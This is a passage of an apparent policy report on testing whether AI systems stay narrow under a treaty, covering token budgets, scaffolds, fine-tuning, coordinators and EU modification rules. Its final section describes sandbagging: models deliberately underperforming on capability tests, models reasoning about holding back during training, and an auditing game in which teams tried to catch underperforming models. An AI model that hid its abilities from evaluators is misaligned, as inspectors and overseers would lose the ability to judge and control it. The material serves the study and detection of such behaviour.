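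AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) then applied the same test to other subjects, measuring how scores changed as the token budget increased. Going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on software engineering tasks by about 25%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, a budget of up to 5 million tokens brought a gain of about 22%.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models on five benchmarks, with up to 100 tasks from each. Every model made ten attempts at each task. In five attempts, it was told after each submission whether the answer was right, and in the other five it received only an acknowledgement. When a model's working memory filled up, the software replaced the earlier work with the model's own summary of it.

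The next table compares scores at the top of the usual published budget range with scores at the study's much larger limit. The last column gives the average gain per tenfold increase in budget.

| Benchmark | Subject | Tokens per attempt | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Computer tasks | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
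| Humanity's Last Exam | Academic knowledge | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software repair | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The small gain on TerminalBench is compatible with AISI's 25%, because it covers less than half of one doubling and all six models were still improving at the limit. On SWE-Bench Pro, some models levelled off and others were still improving slightly at the limit. The FrontierMath average is the least reliable because it comes from only twelve problems and results varied widely between models.

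Newer models generally gained more from large budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while later ones mostly kept improving. McFadyen and colleagues attribute progress between generations mainly to models solving harder tasks, and solving them more reliably, rather than to using fewer tokens. A budget large enough to show the full ability of last year's models may therefore be too small for this year's.

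Feedback also affects scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points when models were told whether each answer was right, but only 8.3 when they were not. Someone breaking into a network can usually see whether an attack worked, so a hacking test without feedback would understate what the model could do for its owner. Open-ended legal advice provides no such signal, so a test with feedback might overstate the model's capability there.

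### Time horizons

To calculate a model's time horizon, testers estimate how long a skilled person needs for each task, fit a curve to the model's success rate as tasks get longer, and find the task length at which the curve falls to a chosen success rate. METR (2026), a research non-profit that tests AI models, uses 50%, while AISI often uses 80%. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. This means the model would complete four in five hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, if the tasks resemble AISI's and the model may use 2.5 million tokens on each.

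The same models have longer horizons when given a larger token budget. AISI estimates that for the best models at hacking, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthens the 80% horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours. The budget also affects how fast the field appears to progress, because the trend for models from the past year is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens.

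The 14-hour figure is rough. In May, the longest task in AISI's set took an expert 12 hours and only six took eight hours or more, so the figure is an extrapolation unless AISI had since added longer tasks. AISI kept the low cap for its trend line because, without it, models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a horizon.

A separate study by Lyptus Research supports this. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, two leading models had a 50% horizon of about three hours with 2 million tokens. The summary *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports that Lyptus gave one of them, GPT-5.3 Codex, 10 million tokens to retry the tasks it had failed, and its horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. Some of that rise may come from the second attempt rather than the extra tokens.

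Longer tasks need more tokens even when a model works efficiently. AISI looked up the fewest tokens any AI agent had needed for each of 289 software and hacking tasks. Tasks that take a person a minute needed thousands of tokens, hour-long tasks needed millions, and week-long tasks needed billions. A fixed token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. The Last Ones, AISI's earlier simulated network, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens. Failing it with a budget of 2.5 million would be almost no evidence that a model lacks the ability.

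An allowance of 50 million tokens is modest compared with the cost of human labor, though a government might object that it is artificially generous. AISI paid about $10 on average for a hacking run with that limit, and never more than $60, which is far less than 14 hours of an expert's time would cost. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, suggests this comparison by separating spending more on the same task, relative to what a person would cost, from taking on larger tasks that would cost more whoever did them.

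### One model under two verdicts

Suppose a state declares a system for protein design, and the treaty caps its hacking score at 20%. AISI and Irregular describe a hypothetical model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens, which is under the cap, and might reach 30% with 50 million, which is over it. They also found that scores rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling adds about the same number of points. In this example, the budget doubles about 4.6 times, and each doubling adds about 5.4 points. The score in percent for a budget of *B* million tokens is therefore about 5 + 17.9 × log₁₀(*B*/2).

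| Tokens per attempt | Hacking score | Verdict under a 20% ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 5% | Permitted |
| 10 million | 17.5% | Permitted |
| 13.8 million | 20% | At the limit |
| 20 million | 22.9% | Prohibited |
| 50 million | 30% | Prohibited |

The model is the same in every row. Its owner could argue in good faith for a budget of 10 million tokens, which is more than many published tests allow, and a rival could argue in equally good faith for 20 million. Adding questions would not settle the disagreement, because it reduces only random error, which can raise or lower a score, while a small token budget always lowers it. A test with 4,800 questions and 2 million tokens for each would produce a precise score that still understates the model's capability.

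### Reporting the whole curve

McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores across a range of token budgets instead of at one. This costs little more than a single test at the largest budget. If testers record how many tokens each run had used when it first succeeded, one set of runs at 50 million tokens also gives the score at every smaller budget. Testing twelve undeclared domains, with 100 tasks each and five runs per task, would take 6,000 runs. At AISI's average of $10 per run, that would cost $60,000, which is little for a government. At a billion tokens per run, which a recent model used on a programming benchmark, it would cost about $1.2 million if costs rose in proportion.

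METR points out that an agent may work differently if it is told its token limit, as a person would with a day rather than a week. The first 2 million tokens of a long run are therefore not quite the same as a run planned for 2 million, and the annex would have to specify what testers tell the model about that limit.

Current reporting falls far short of what a treaty would need. Of 61 published sources that McFadyen and colleagues reviewed, 69% gave no token limit and 46% did not state how many answers a model could submit. Two governments could therefore cite different published scores for the same model without being able to explain the difference.

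With a full curve, inspectors can tell whether a low score is still rising or has leveled off. A score of 5% that has barely changed since 2 million tokens is much better evidence of narrowness than the 5% in the worked example. But the curve ends at the largest budget tested, and the owner may be able to use a larger one.

### Testing until scores level off

If scores eventually stop rising, testers could keep increasing the budget until they do. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), an analysis from a fellowship with MIRI's governance team, offers some support for this approach. It looked at models from successive half-years and found diminishing returns from using more tokens in every period. The evidence is weaker for any single model, because most of the curves average the ten best models at each level of token use, so different models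 can supply different parts of the same curve. The number of tokens models could use productively also generally grew over time.

A treaty would need an exact definition of levelling off. METR notes that a score at the plateau is not well defined if the curve never flattens. McFadyen and colleagues call growth weak when it falls below 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens. They measure it over the last doubling of tokens, which makes the limit 0.3 points. In a test with 500 attempts, one success during that doubling would add 0.2 points and two would add 0.4, so a single lucky run could decide whether the curve counted as flat.

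A more serious problem arose on HealthBench, where at least 99.5% of attempts ended because the model had submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row. The models hardly ever came near the 10-million-token limit, so the results do not show what they could have done with it. Because all six models levelled off within the usual budget, a tester could easily take the flat curve as the limit of their medical ability.

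Splitting the budget for one long attempt between ten short ones raised the average success rate on medical conversations from 0.50 to 0.78. McFadyen and colleagues counted a conversation as solved if any attempt scored above 0.38, the median. An owner would benefit fully only if someone could pick out the best answer, which may be difficult in medicine but is easier in hacking, where the attack either works or fails. On FrontierMath, however, three of the newest models did worse with ten attempts than with one long run. A stopping rule would therefore have to require a plateau under both arrangements, which roughly doubles the testing needed.

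Two existing rules save money in different ways. AISI's *Optimal stopping* (2026) introduces a tool that ends a test once the estimated score is precise or has stopped changing. It saved 57% to 97% of the planned runs in AISI's trials, and it requires extra data when the success rate is below 1%, because the test may be meant to find a single rare success. The tool determines how many runs are enough, but not whether each run is long enough. Irregular proposed the other rule, which is to find the budget with the lowest cost per success. That is sensible for a company with a limited budget, but a state may be willing to pay ten times the most efficient price for a successful attack.

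A plateau is still the best evidence from scores alone that a system lacks a capability, as long as testers have varied the number of attempts and the feedback as well as the number of tokens. This evidence applies only to the tested tasks and to the software around the model at the time, and the owner may later improve that software or retrain the model.

### Forecasts from cheaper runs

Inspectors could try to predict the score at a huge budget from tests at smaller ones. The formula in the worked example does this and would be useful for a model that starts at 5%. But if a model scores zero at every budget they can test, inspectors have no trend to extrapolate, and they would expect a narrow system to score zero outside its domain.

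*Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) describes a way around this for forecasts about larger models rather than larger budgets. The researchers made each problem gradually easier, for example by showing the model part of a worked solution. Small models that scored near zero on the original problems improved smoothly as the hints grew, and the researchers used that pattern to forecast how larger models would do without hints. The median forecast error fell from 21 percentage points to 4.3. In one case, an ordinary forecast was 13 points too low for a model that scored 25.9%, an error that would clear a prohibited system under a 20% ceiling.

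Nobody has shown that hints can predict what a fixed model would do with more tokens, and AISI lists forecasting from cheaper runs as an open problem. Hints might still help inspectors interpret scores of zero. A general model that just misses solving a contract law problem should improve quickly when it sees half of the solution, while a model with no grasp of law or language should not. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested only general language models, so someone would first have to test this on narrow models.

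Forecasting from one unfinished run looks unpromising. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), language models predicted the rest of a training run from its first fifth, and the best did well on smooth curves. But their forecasts of a single AI research agent's progress were no better than assuming the score would stay the same. Reading several runs of each task together worked better, at least for ranking tasks by how much improvement was still to come.

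Statisticians can also treat a run that hits its limit as incomplete data instead of a failure. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026) uses this approach to predict how many tokens an agent needs to succeed. Its guarantee holds on average over a stream of tasks, not for each one, so the prediction could be wrong for the dangerous task that inspectors care about most. Inspectors can use these forecasts, which take little compute, to choose which domains need a more compute-intensive test, but the forecasts are too unreliable to clear a system without one.

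### Safety margins

The parties could instead accept a limited test and lower the ceiling to compensate. Suppose they worry about what a system can do with 50 million tokens but test with only 10 million. In the worked example, the score rises 12.5 points between those budgets, so the ceiling would have to drop from 20% to 7.5%. If they tested with only 2 million tokens, the ceiling would have to drop to −5%, which no system could meet because scores can't go below zero.

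A lower ceiling wrongly flags more permitted systems. A medical assistant whose true score outside its field is 5%, however many tokens it uses, would exceed a 7.5% ceiling by chance about 13% of the time on a 100-question test. Across twelve such domains with independent errors, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 81%.

A safety margin added to the test score has to be based on earlier models, which are a poor guide if newer models gain more from extra tokens. It is safer to add the margin to the token budget. Testers could allow ten times as many tokens as the owner would plausibly use, which costs money but does not penalise a system whose score stays flat. However, it is difficult to guess how much a government would spend on an ability it badly wanted.

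Training records offer some evidence that a system lacks a capability, and this evidence does not depend on test budgets. Ruiloba Portilla found that models with a tenth of the training compute needed about 14 times as many tokens to reach 70% on a set of difficult science questions, and that beyond some point extra tokens stopped helping. A low score is therefore stronger evidence that a capability is absent if the system had a small training run. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates how high models with a given amount of training compute can score after further training, but warns that models trained with an unusual method could exceed the estimate. This evidence would be weakest under an agreement like MIRI's, because the systems that most need to be certified as narrow are the ones allowed to exceed the training limit.

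## Capability added after the test

Inspectors who certify a model as narrow have tested one version of it, with particular software and tools. After they leave, the owner can improve the model and everything around it with far less computation than the original training took. Suppose a retrained assistant like GPT-4b micro scores 15% in hacking under a 20% ceiling. Its owner could raise that score in four ways:

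1. Replace the scaffold. A basic scaffold passes the task to the model and runs the commands it writes. A better one also keeps notes during long tasks, retries failed steps and has a second copy of the model check the work.
2. Add tools, such as a search engine or a program for analysing software.
3. Fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples.
4. Connect it to other permitted systems under a coordinator, which divides a task and gives each part to the system that does it best.

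The times in the table are rough estimates for an owner with experienced engineers.

| Addition | What changes | How fast | What an outsider could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | The software around the model | Minutes to install, longer to develop | Nothing without access to the owner's computers |
| Tools | What the model can look up or operate | Minutes to days | New network traffic, if the tool runs on another machine |
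| Fine-tuning | The model's parameters | Hours to weeks | A changed model file, if inspectors can check it |
| Coordinator | The links between systems | Days to weeks | Traffic between systems that each still pass their own tests |

MIRI's limit on further training would apply only to the fine-tuning, and only above 10²³ FLOP.

### How much a scaffold can add

Researchers disagree about how much scaffolds matter. In *Just a Wrapper?* (August 2026), Gundlach, Brown and colleagues studied 18 models on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public record of AI agents' performance and costs on programming, web browsing and scientific tasks. HAL typically runs a model with both a general-purpose scaffold and one built for the benchmark. In the strongest cases, the specialised scaffold matched the general-purpose one's accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost, a saving the researchers compare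 to two years of falling AI prices. After allowing for cost and for differences between benchmarks, they found that scaffolds explained more of the variation in scores than models did.

Token savings like these would undermine a treaty test with a fixed token budget. The hypothetical model that scored 5% in hacking with 2 million tokens needed 50 million to reach 30%. A scaffold that let it do the same work with one twenty-fifth of the tokens would raise its score to 30% within the original 2 million.

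Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge several limitations of the HAL results. The gains are measured against HAL's own general-purpose scaffold and would look much larger against a weaker baseline, such as one without tools. The specialised scaffolds may fit their benchmarks too closely to help with other work. Most of them also appear on only one benchmark, so it is hard to separate the scaffold's effect from the benchmark's. There is too little data over time to show whether scaffolds have improved or how much better they could get. On GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, the specialised scaffold improved some models' performance and worsened that of others.

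Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, analysed 166 public runs of SWE-bench Verified, the set of software repairs, and reached a different result. Of the 111 models in those runs, 93 appeared with only one scaffold, so their scores could not be used to separate the model's effect from the scaffold's. Bulut therefore did a separate analysis of the 35 runs in which every model had at least two scaffolds and every scaffold at least two models. In that analysis, the model accounted for 81% of the variation in ability, the scaffold for 14% and the particular pairing for 5%. Because these runs covered only ten models and ten scaffolds, the scaffold's share could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 39%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of computer tasks, the scaffold's share was 8%.

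Two other comparisons also gave conflicting results on whether the model or the scaffold affects scores more. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, ran eight models with two scaffolds each on 54 benchmarks and found that the range in scores between models was about five times the range between scaffolds. But on *DeltaScience* (2026), a benchmark of scientific problems, replacing one model's scaffold raised its score by 11 points, while replacing the model raised the score by only 5 or 6.

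Part of the disagreement comes from which models and scaffolds each study compared. In a sample with both very weak and very strong models, models will account for more of the variation. Inspectors only need to know whether a new scaffold could take a particular model over a ceiling, which is possible even if scaffolds account for just 14% of the variation. By Bulut's estimates, a scaffold one standard deviation better than average would raise a model's chance of solving a given task from 15% to about 31%. Some measured gaps are larger. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that on HAL, GPT-5 at its medium setting scored 46% with SWE-agent, a scaffold built for software repair, and 12% with the general-purpose scaffold. Of these two scaffolds, only SWE-agent would put GPT-5 over a 20% ceiling.

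Older studies suggest that the gain also depends on how much a model has already been trained for agent work. In a 2023 survey summarised in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson and others estimated that additions such as tools, prompting and scaffolds typically improved scores as much as increasing training compute 5 to 30 times would have. Adapting a model to use them cost less than 10% as much as the original training, and often less than 0.1%.

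In 2024 METR tested versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks. The raw model, trained only to predict text, scored 5%, and OpenAI's further training raised this to 30%. METR then added better prompts, tools, and a second model to choose between possible actions. The score rose to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant. METR still expected substantial room for improvement, partly because it had only limited access to the model for fine-tuning.

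Both studies used models that are now several generations old, so their figures are a poor guide to today's systems. But the studies suggest that a state could submit a raw model for inspection and then train it for agent work after it passes. To close this loophole, testers would need the right to do that training themselves before the test.

### Whether additions broaden a narrow model

The studies of scaffolds all used general language models. A scaffold helps such a model use its existing abilities better, but RFdiffusion has no legal or programming ability for a scaffold to improve. Software could run RFdiffusion thousands of times and keep the best protein shapes, but this would only make it better at designing proteins, not more general.

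One improvement could, however, take a retrained assistant over several ceilings at once. Shi and colleagues found that a single common factor explained most of the variation across their 54 benchmarks, so models that did better on one usually did better on many. If GPT-4b micro had kept weak abilities in law, mathematics and hacking, one new scaffold might strengthen all three.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) provide some direct evidence on specialist models in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained models that process protein sequences much as language models process text, but left one category of proteins out of the training data as a safeguard. This made the models worse at handling those proteins, but fine-tuning on the missing data restored the lost performance. Even for the largest model, with 3 billion parameters,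 fine-tuning took no more than 20 hours on a single H100 chip and cost about $80. It used roughly 1/4,000 of the computation allowed by MIRI's limit on further training.

The fine-tuned models were still protein models, and they became slightly worse at handling other proteins. The result therefore matters more for danger ceilings than for telling narrow systems from general ones, because a permitted specialist could quickly regain a restricted ability within its own field. It also bears on models like GPT-4b micro. Maiwald and colleagues cite studies of language models in which a few hundred steps of fine-tuning undid attempts to remove an ability after training. If further training on protein data only suppressed such a model's other skills, its owner might be able to restore them with similarly little fine-tuning.

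Specialist models may also have learned more than their training task suggests. Breslow, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners*, studied Evo 2, a model trained mainly to predict the next letter in a DNA sequence. They wrote abstract pattern puzzles in the four letters of DNA and gave the model solved examples before each new puzzle. Its performance improved steadily with the logarithm of the number of examples, as did that of language models on text versions of the same puzzles. Evo 2 had apparently learned to pick up new patterns from its input, although nobody had trained it to.

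That is evidence of some general learning ability inside a narrow model, but the ability is hard to use outside genetics. *HyenaDNA* (2023), a paper on an earlier DNA model, points out that a vocabulary of a few DNA letters has no symbols for expressing a new task, such as labels for classifying examples. The model needed brief tuning to learn to use DNA letters as labels. To get legal advice from such a model, an owner would have to translate contracts into DNA letters and hope the model could reason about them, or retrain it to read and write text, which would come close to building a new model. What a model can read and write is therefore useful evidence of narrowness, because inspectors can check it directly and it doesn't depend on how well they elicited the model's abilities.

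None of these experiments turned a narrow system into a general one. The risk that a narrow system will gain broader capabilities is greatest if it began as a general model and can still process ordinary language.

### Narrow systems under a general coordinator

An owner could also combine several narrow systems. Under the domain count, a system may be strong in up to three domains, so four permitted systems could together cover twelve of the thirteen.

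*KALAVAI* (2026) describes a small working version. Its developers took three copies of a language model with 410 million parameters and fine-tuned one on code, one on science and one on fiction. They then joined these specialists with a router, a component that sends each token to the most suitable one. The combined model predicted text in each field as well as that field's specialist did. But the specialists all came from the same starting model, which presumably made them easier to join than RFdiffusion and a navigation program would be.

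A system that covers twelve domains also needs something to divide up a problem that involves several of them. *OptAgent* (2026), a study of AI agents that help run buildings, compared 25 combinations of larger and smaller coordinators and specialists. A stronger coordinator brought large gains even with small specialists, but stronger specialists helped little under a weak coordinator, because it could give them the wrong tasks or put the steps in the wrong order.

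A good coordinator can be small. *TRINITY* (2025) trained one by adjusting only about 10,000 parameters, and it outperformed each of the models it directed, even on four benchmarks absent from its training. In *ToolOrchestra* (2025), a coordinator with 8 billion parameters used written descriptions to direct models it had never worked with. But its workers included general models such as Claude Opus 4.1, and *TRINITY* and *OptAgent* also used language models as workers. These results show that a small coordinator can get more out of capable language models, but they don't establish that it could build a general system from programs like RFdiffusion.

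A program that can divide any task among narrow AI systems has to understand a wide range of tasks, so it would probably fail a test of narrowness. Inspectors could therefore concentrate on finding these coordinating programs. People can also coordinate narrow systems, as they already do in laboratories that use several specialised programs, but much more slowly.

### What the treaty should count

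A treaty could apply its limits to the model, to the deployed system, or to every system a state could assemble from permitted parts.

The model is the easiest part to define because it is a fixed file. But a limit on models alone would not account for the difference between GPT-5's scores of 12% and 46%, which came from the same file. *DeltaScience* concludes that testers should evaluate a particular version of a model together with its scaffold. Under a treaty, however, the owner could install a weak scaffold for the inspection and a better one the next day.

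Counting every possible combination comes closest to what a rival state fears. It would also close the kind of gap SALT II left when it let a permitted tanker extend the range of a Backfire bomber. But ten permitted systems can form 1,013 groups of two or more, even without counting the choice of scaffolds and tools. Bulut's method could help inspectors decide which scaffolds to try. When it had data on a model and a scaffold separately but not together, it predicted their joint score with an average error of 7.4 points. That is accurate enough for choosing tests but not for clearing a model near a 20% ceiling.

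A workable rule would certify the model but test it with scaffolds and tools that the inspectors choose. To measure a model's maximum capability, Gundlach and colleagues recommend running it under several scaffolds and taking the best result. The treaty could also treat any AI systems that automatically exchange outputs as a single system, which would need its own test. Owners would have to report connecting two permitted systems, but would need no further certificate if they never connected them.

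### When a modified model counts as new

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which also set the 10²³ FLOP presumption, already include a rule for deciding when a change produces a new model. If the original developer changes a general-purpose model, the Commission treats it as the same model throughout its life. If another company changes it, that company takes on a developer's duties only when the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission presumes such an effect when the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. The threshold is relative because training a larger model on the same additional data takes more compute.

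Most fine-tuning falls below this threshold, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. In a treaty, the threshold would miss changes like the one made to the protein models. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter for each token, the largest model took about 5.7 × 10²¹ FLOP to train. Restoring its missing ability took at most 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 0.4% as much. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) proposes a stricter rule, which would count fine-tuning towards legal limits once it exceeded 15% of the original compute, either in one run or in total. Adding up the runs would stop an owner from avoiding the rule by splitting a large modification into small ones, but the protein model's fine-tuning would still fall far below 15%.

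Responsibility for changes below the EU's threshold is also unclear. The law firm Orrick, in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), reads the guidelines as implying that the original developer usually remains responsible, even for changes someone else made. A treaty would have to assign responsibility for every copy, including any that a state had exported.

Another part of the guidelines is a better model for treaty exemptions. A developer who wins an exception from the systemic-risk tier must notify the European Commission again if the facts behind the exception change substantially, and the Commission can then reverse its decision. A treaty certificate could list the facts it depends on, such as the model file, the permitted tools and the connections to other systems, and lapse if any of them changed.

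The AI Act has a separate rule for high-risk AI systems, as opposed to models. An unplanned change counts as a "substantial modification" if it affects the system's compliance with the law or alters its intended purpose. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) warns that intended purpose is harder to identify for general-purpose and agentic systems. A declared purpose would be an even weaker guide in a treaty, because a dishonest owner would keep declaring protein design as the system's purpose after adding other capabilities.

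Inspectors could instead measure how much a model's behaviour has changed. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the European Commission's research service, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) propose comparing a model's capability profiles from before and after a modification. They would add up the absolute changes across all capabilities and call the model new if the total exceeded a threshold set by policymakers. They also discuss using only the largest single change.

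The total change in a model's scores can hide a treaty breach that the largest change in any one domain would reveal. Suppose a model scores 5% in each of twelve undeclared domains, and the treaty sets a ceiling of 20% for each. One modification adds 2 points in every domain, and another adds 24 points in hacking alone. Both add 24 points in total, but only the second breaks the ceiling, by raising the hacking score to 29%. Inspectors should also compare each version with the one they originally certified, because ten successive changes of 2 points could take a model from 5% to 25% in a domain without a large jump.

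Both measures require testing the modified model, so inspectors cannot use them to decide when a new test is due. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest using the computation and data involved in a modification as quicker indicators, once experiments have shown how well these predict changes in behaviour. They doubt that anyone will soon be able to guarantee in advance how far fine-tuning can change a model. They do not count scaffolds or tools as changes to the model, so a treaty that used their method would need separate rules for both.

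### Retests, margins and limits on connections

A treaty could require a new test whenever the model file changes, the system gains a tool or the owner connects it to another AI system. Retesting after every scaffold edit would be impractical, since engineers may make several a day. Inspectors could instead retest all certified models when a much better scaffold becomes available anywhere. They would also need tests at fixed intervals, because an owner might not report a change.

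Another remedy is to set the test limit low enough to allow for later gains. Epoch AI recommends a "safety buffer", which would restrict a model if later additions are likely to make its abilities dangerous. Bulut's estimates give a rough idea of how large the buffer would need to be. If all tasks were equally difficult, a model would have to score below about 9% to stay under 20% after gaining a scaffold one standard deviation better, or below about 4% if the scaffold were two standard deviations better. RFdiffusion would meet either limit, but a medical assistant might not. A gain of 34 points, like GPT-5's, would put any model over a 20% ceiling, however low it scored at first.

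Limiting a system's tools and connections avoids the need to predict such gains. A treaty could require a certified protein model to run on computers with no internet access, a fixed list of programs and no link to other AI systems. Inspectors can check cables and network traffic more easily than they can measure ability. The list should be based on what the programs can do, because having fewer tools may not weaken a system. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* reports a case in which cutting an agent's tools from 15 to 2 raised its success rate from 80% to 100%. Isolation would also slow honest work, since laboratories often pass designs automatically from one program to the next, and it would not restrict a second copy of the model on another machine.

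Continued testing has a similar weakness. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* explains that test results put an upper limit on a model's danger only if the testers are at least as capable as the people who might misuse it. A team of 100 full-time contractors is probably more capable than lone terrorists, but no team can anticipate everything that AI researchers will discover. Redwood Research therefore recommends forecasting improvements and repeating the tests as methods advance. This works if the model stays secure on the developer's servers, where the developer can notice a dangerous improvement and respond.

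Under a treaty, the developer itself may make the dangerous improvement. A state laboratory could have more engineers than the inspectorate, know its own model better and keep its best scaffold secret. Periodic tests would show inspectors what publicly known methods can add, but a determined owner could improve the model between tests. Some fine-tuning takes only a day, and annual tests would leave a year to do it. For a retrained general assistant, inspectors would need to keep every copy on computers that both sides monitor, so that they could detect a change when it happened rather than at the next test.

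## Deliberate underperformance on tests

An owner can hold a model back during an inspection as well as improve it afterward. Suppose a protein model built from a general assistant, like GPT-4b micro, scores 5% in law and hacking. The inspectors chose the scaffold and allowed plenty of tokens to address unintentional causes of a low score. The model may still be sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on the test.

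*Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes sandbagging that a developer builds in from sandbagging that nobody intended. The test score looks the same in both cases. If the developer built the sandbagging in, the inspectors are working against the owner, but if nobody intended it, the owner has been misled too and has some reason to help.

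### Who gains from a low score

Most developers now want high scores. Dangerous-capability evaluations are a partial exception, since a low result can spare a developer the cost of extra safeguards. A treaty would create a much stronger incentive to score low. If a state could keep a huge medical model trained under a carveout only if it scored low in law and hacking, those low scores would be worth as much to the state as the training run. The model's owner might also be a government, with power over the laboratory and any employee who considered talking to the inspectors.

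Developers can already weaken a model in one field without telling its users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 at first described invisible limits on AI-development requests, which Anthropic soon replaced with a switch to an older model. The limits were meant to prevent misuse, not to fool testers, but they show that a low score in one field can result from a product decision.

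A model could also underperform without its owner's knowledge. In one experiment in *Propensities Please* (2026), researchers told a model that its goal was to help as many users as possible, and that a high score on a dangerous-capability test would lead to changes that kept it from doing so. A treaty would create a real version of that situation, since a general model that did its best on the tests might be deleted.

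*Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models sometimes reasoned explicitly about holding back during training when they had enough information about it, but mostly lacked the tendency to act on such plans. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (Mowshowitz, November 2026) discussed a finding that also bears on how models act. *Plan B for Alignment* (Brazilek and Ornament, 2026) summarises it as models showing less ability when a test seems to be about safety and more when it seems to be about capability. Inspectors could present the same tasks both ways and compare the scores, though nobody has tried this with treaty-style tests.

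Developers' own checks for sandbagging are limited. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a review of 800 transcripts, 500 from biology and chemistry tests and 300 from hacking tests. An AI grader rated none above 1 out of 10 for sandbagging. This is reasonable evidence against clumsy underperformance, but a transcript review can only find sandbagging that shows in the text.

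### The auditing game

The best evidence on whether testers can catch sandbagging comes from a contest that AISI ran with the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, December 2025) reported the results. A red team of three or four people prepared five language models. Two, Cedar and Oak, scored lower on some tests than they could have. The other three did not sandbag but had features meant to arouse suspicion, such as switching languages mid-answer.

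A blue team of similar size had to identify which models were deliberately underperforming, and on which tests. The tests covered reasoning, programming, hacking, science questions and noughts and crosses. The blue team did not know how the red team had made the models, but it could compare them with a small model that it knew to be honest.

In the first phase the blue team had 160 person-hours. It read transcripts, tried different prompts and used probes, which are simple programs trained to recognise signs of deception in a model's internal activity. In the second phase it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. The table gives the team's stated confidence that each model was sandbagging.

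| Model | Truth | After phase one | After phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperforms on many tests | 25% (wrong) | 96% (right) |
| Oak | Underperforms only at hacking | 93% (right) | 49% (wrong) |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% (wrong) | 92% (wrong) |
| Maple | Honest | 91% (wrong) | 49% (right) |
| Yew | Honest | 95% (wrong) | 95% (wrong) |

The blue team classified one model of five correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Coin flips would have got two or three right on average. After the first phase, the team flagged all three honest models as underperformers and wrote "we are confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Its exact confidence percentages mean little, because the rules rewarded figures above 90% for underperformers and below 50% for honest models, and the team probably adjusted its figures to match.

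Yew is the most worrying case for a treaty. It was a copy of the small honest model the blue team used for comparison, altered only to look larger. The team expected more from a model of that apparent size and found its ordinary mistakes suspicious. Inspectors from a rival state might misjudge a genuine specialist in the same way. If they believe that a large medical model must be able to write software, they will take every failed program as deliberate underperformance.

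The red team's effort also mattered. In a practice game with simpler models, the blue team had only 40 person-hours but caught one of the two deliberately underperforming models and wrongly flagged no models. A state with a large training run at stake would presumably try harder than the red team did in either game.

### What one correct example did

Training helped the blue team most in the second phase. The team took one example of another model solving a test question correctly, trained the suspect model on it repeatedly, and tested the model again. Cedar's scores rose sharply across several tests, which revealed that it had been underperforming. The blue team ran out of time before it could try this on Oak's hacking test. The researchers tried it after the game, and Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points. In every case they tried, training on a single correct example from the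 test itself restored the underperforming model's full ability.

The same training also raised some honest models' scores. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions, and the blue team still believed it was sandbagging. The small comparison model gained 10 points on a set of reasoning tasks. Almost any model could score near-perfectly at noughts and crosses, because the computer opponent always played the same way and the model could repeat the winning moves from the example. The size of a gain was also an unreliable measure of how much a model had been holding back. Oak had been holding back only about 13 points at hacking but gained well over twice that.

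Training a model on examples from one subject did not always reveal its ability in another. Cedar held back broadly, and training it on a science question also improved its hacking by 17 points. Oak held back only at hacking, and examples from other subjects made no difference to its hacking. An owner who wanted to hide one dangerous skill would have a model more like Oak than Cedar.

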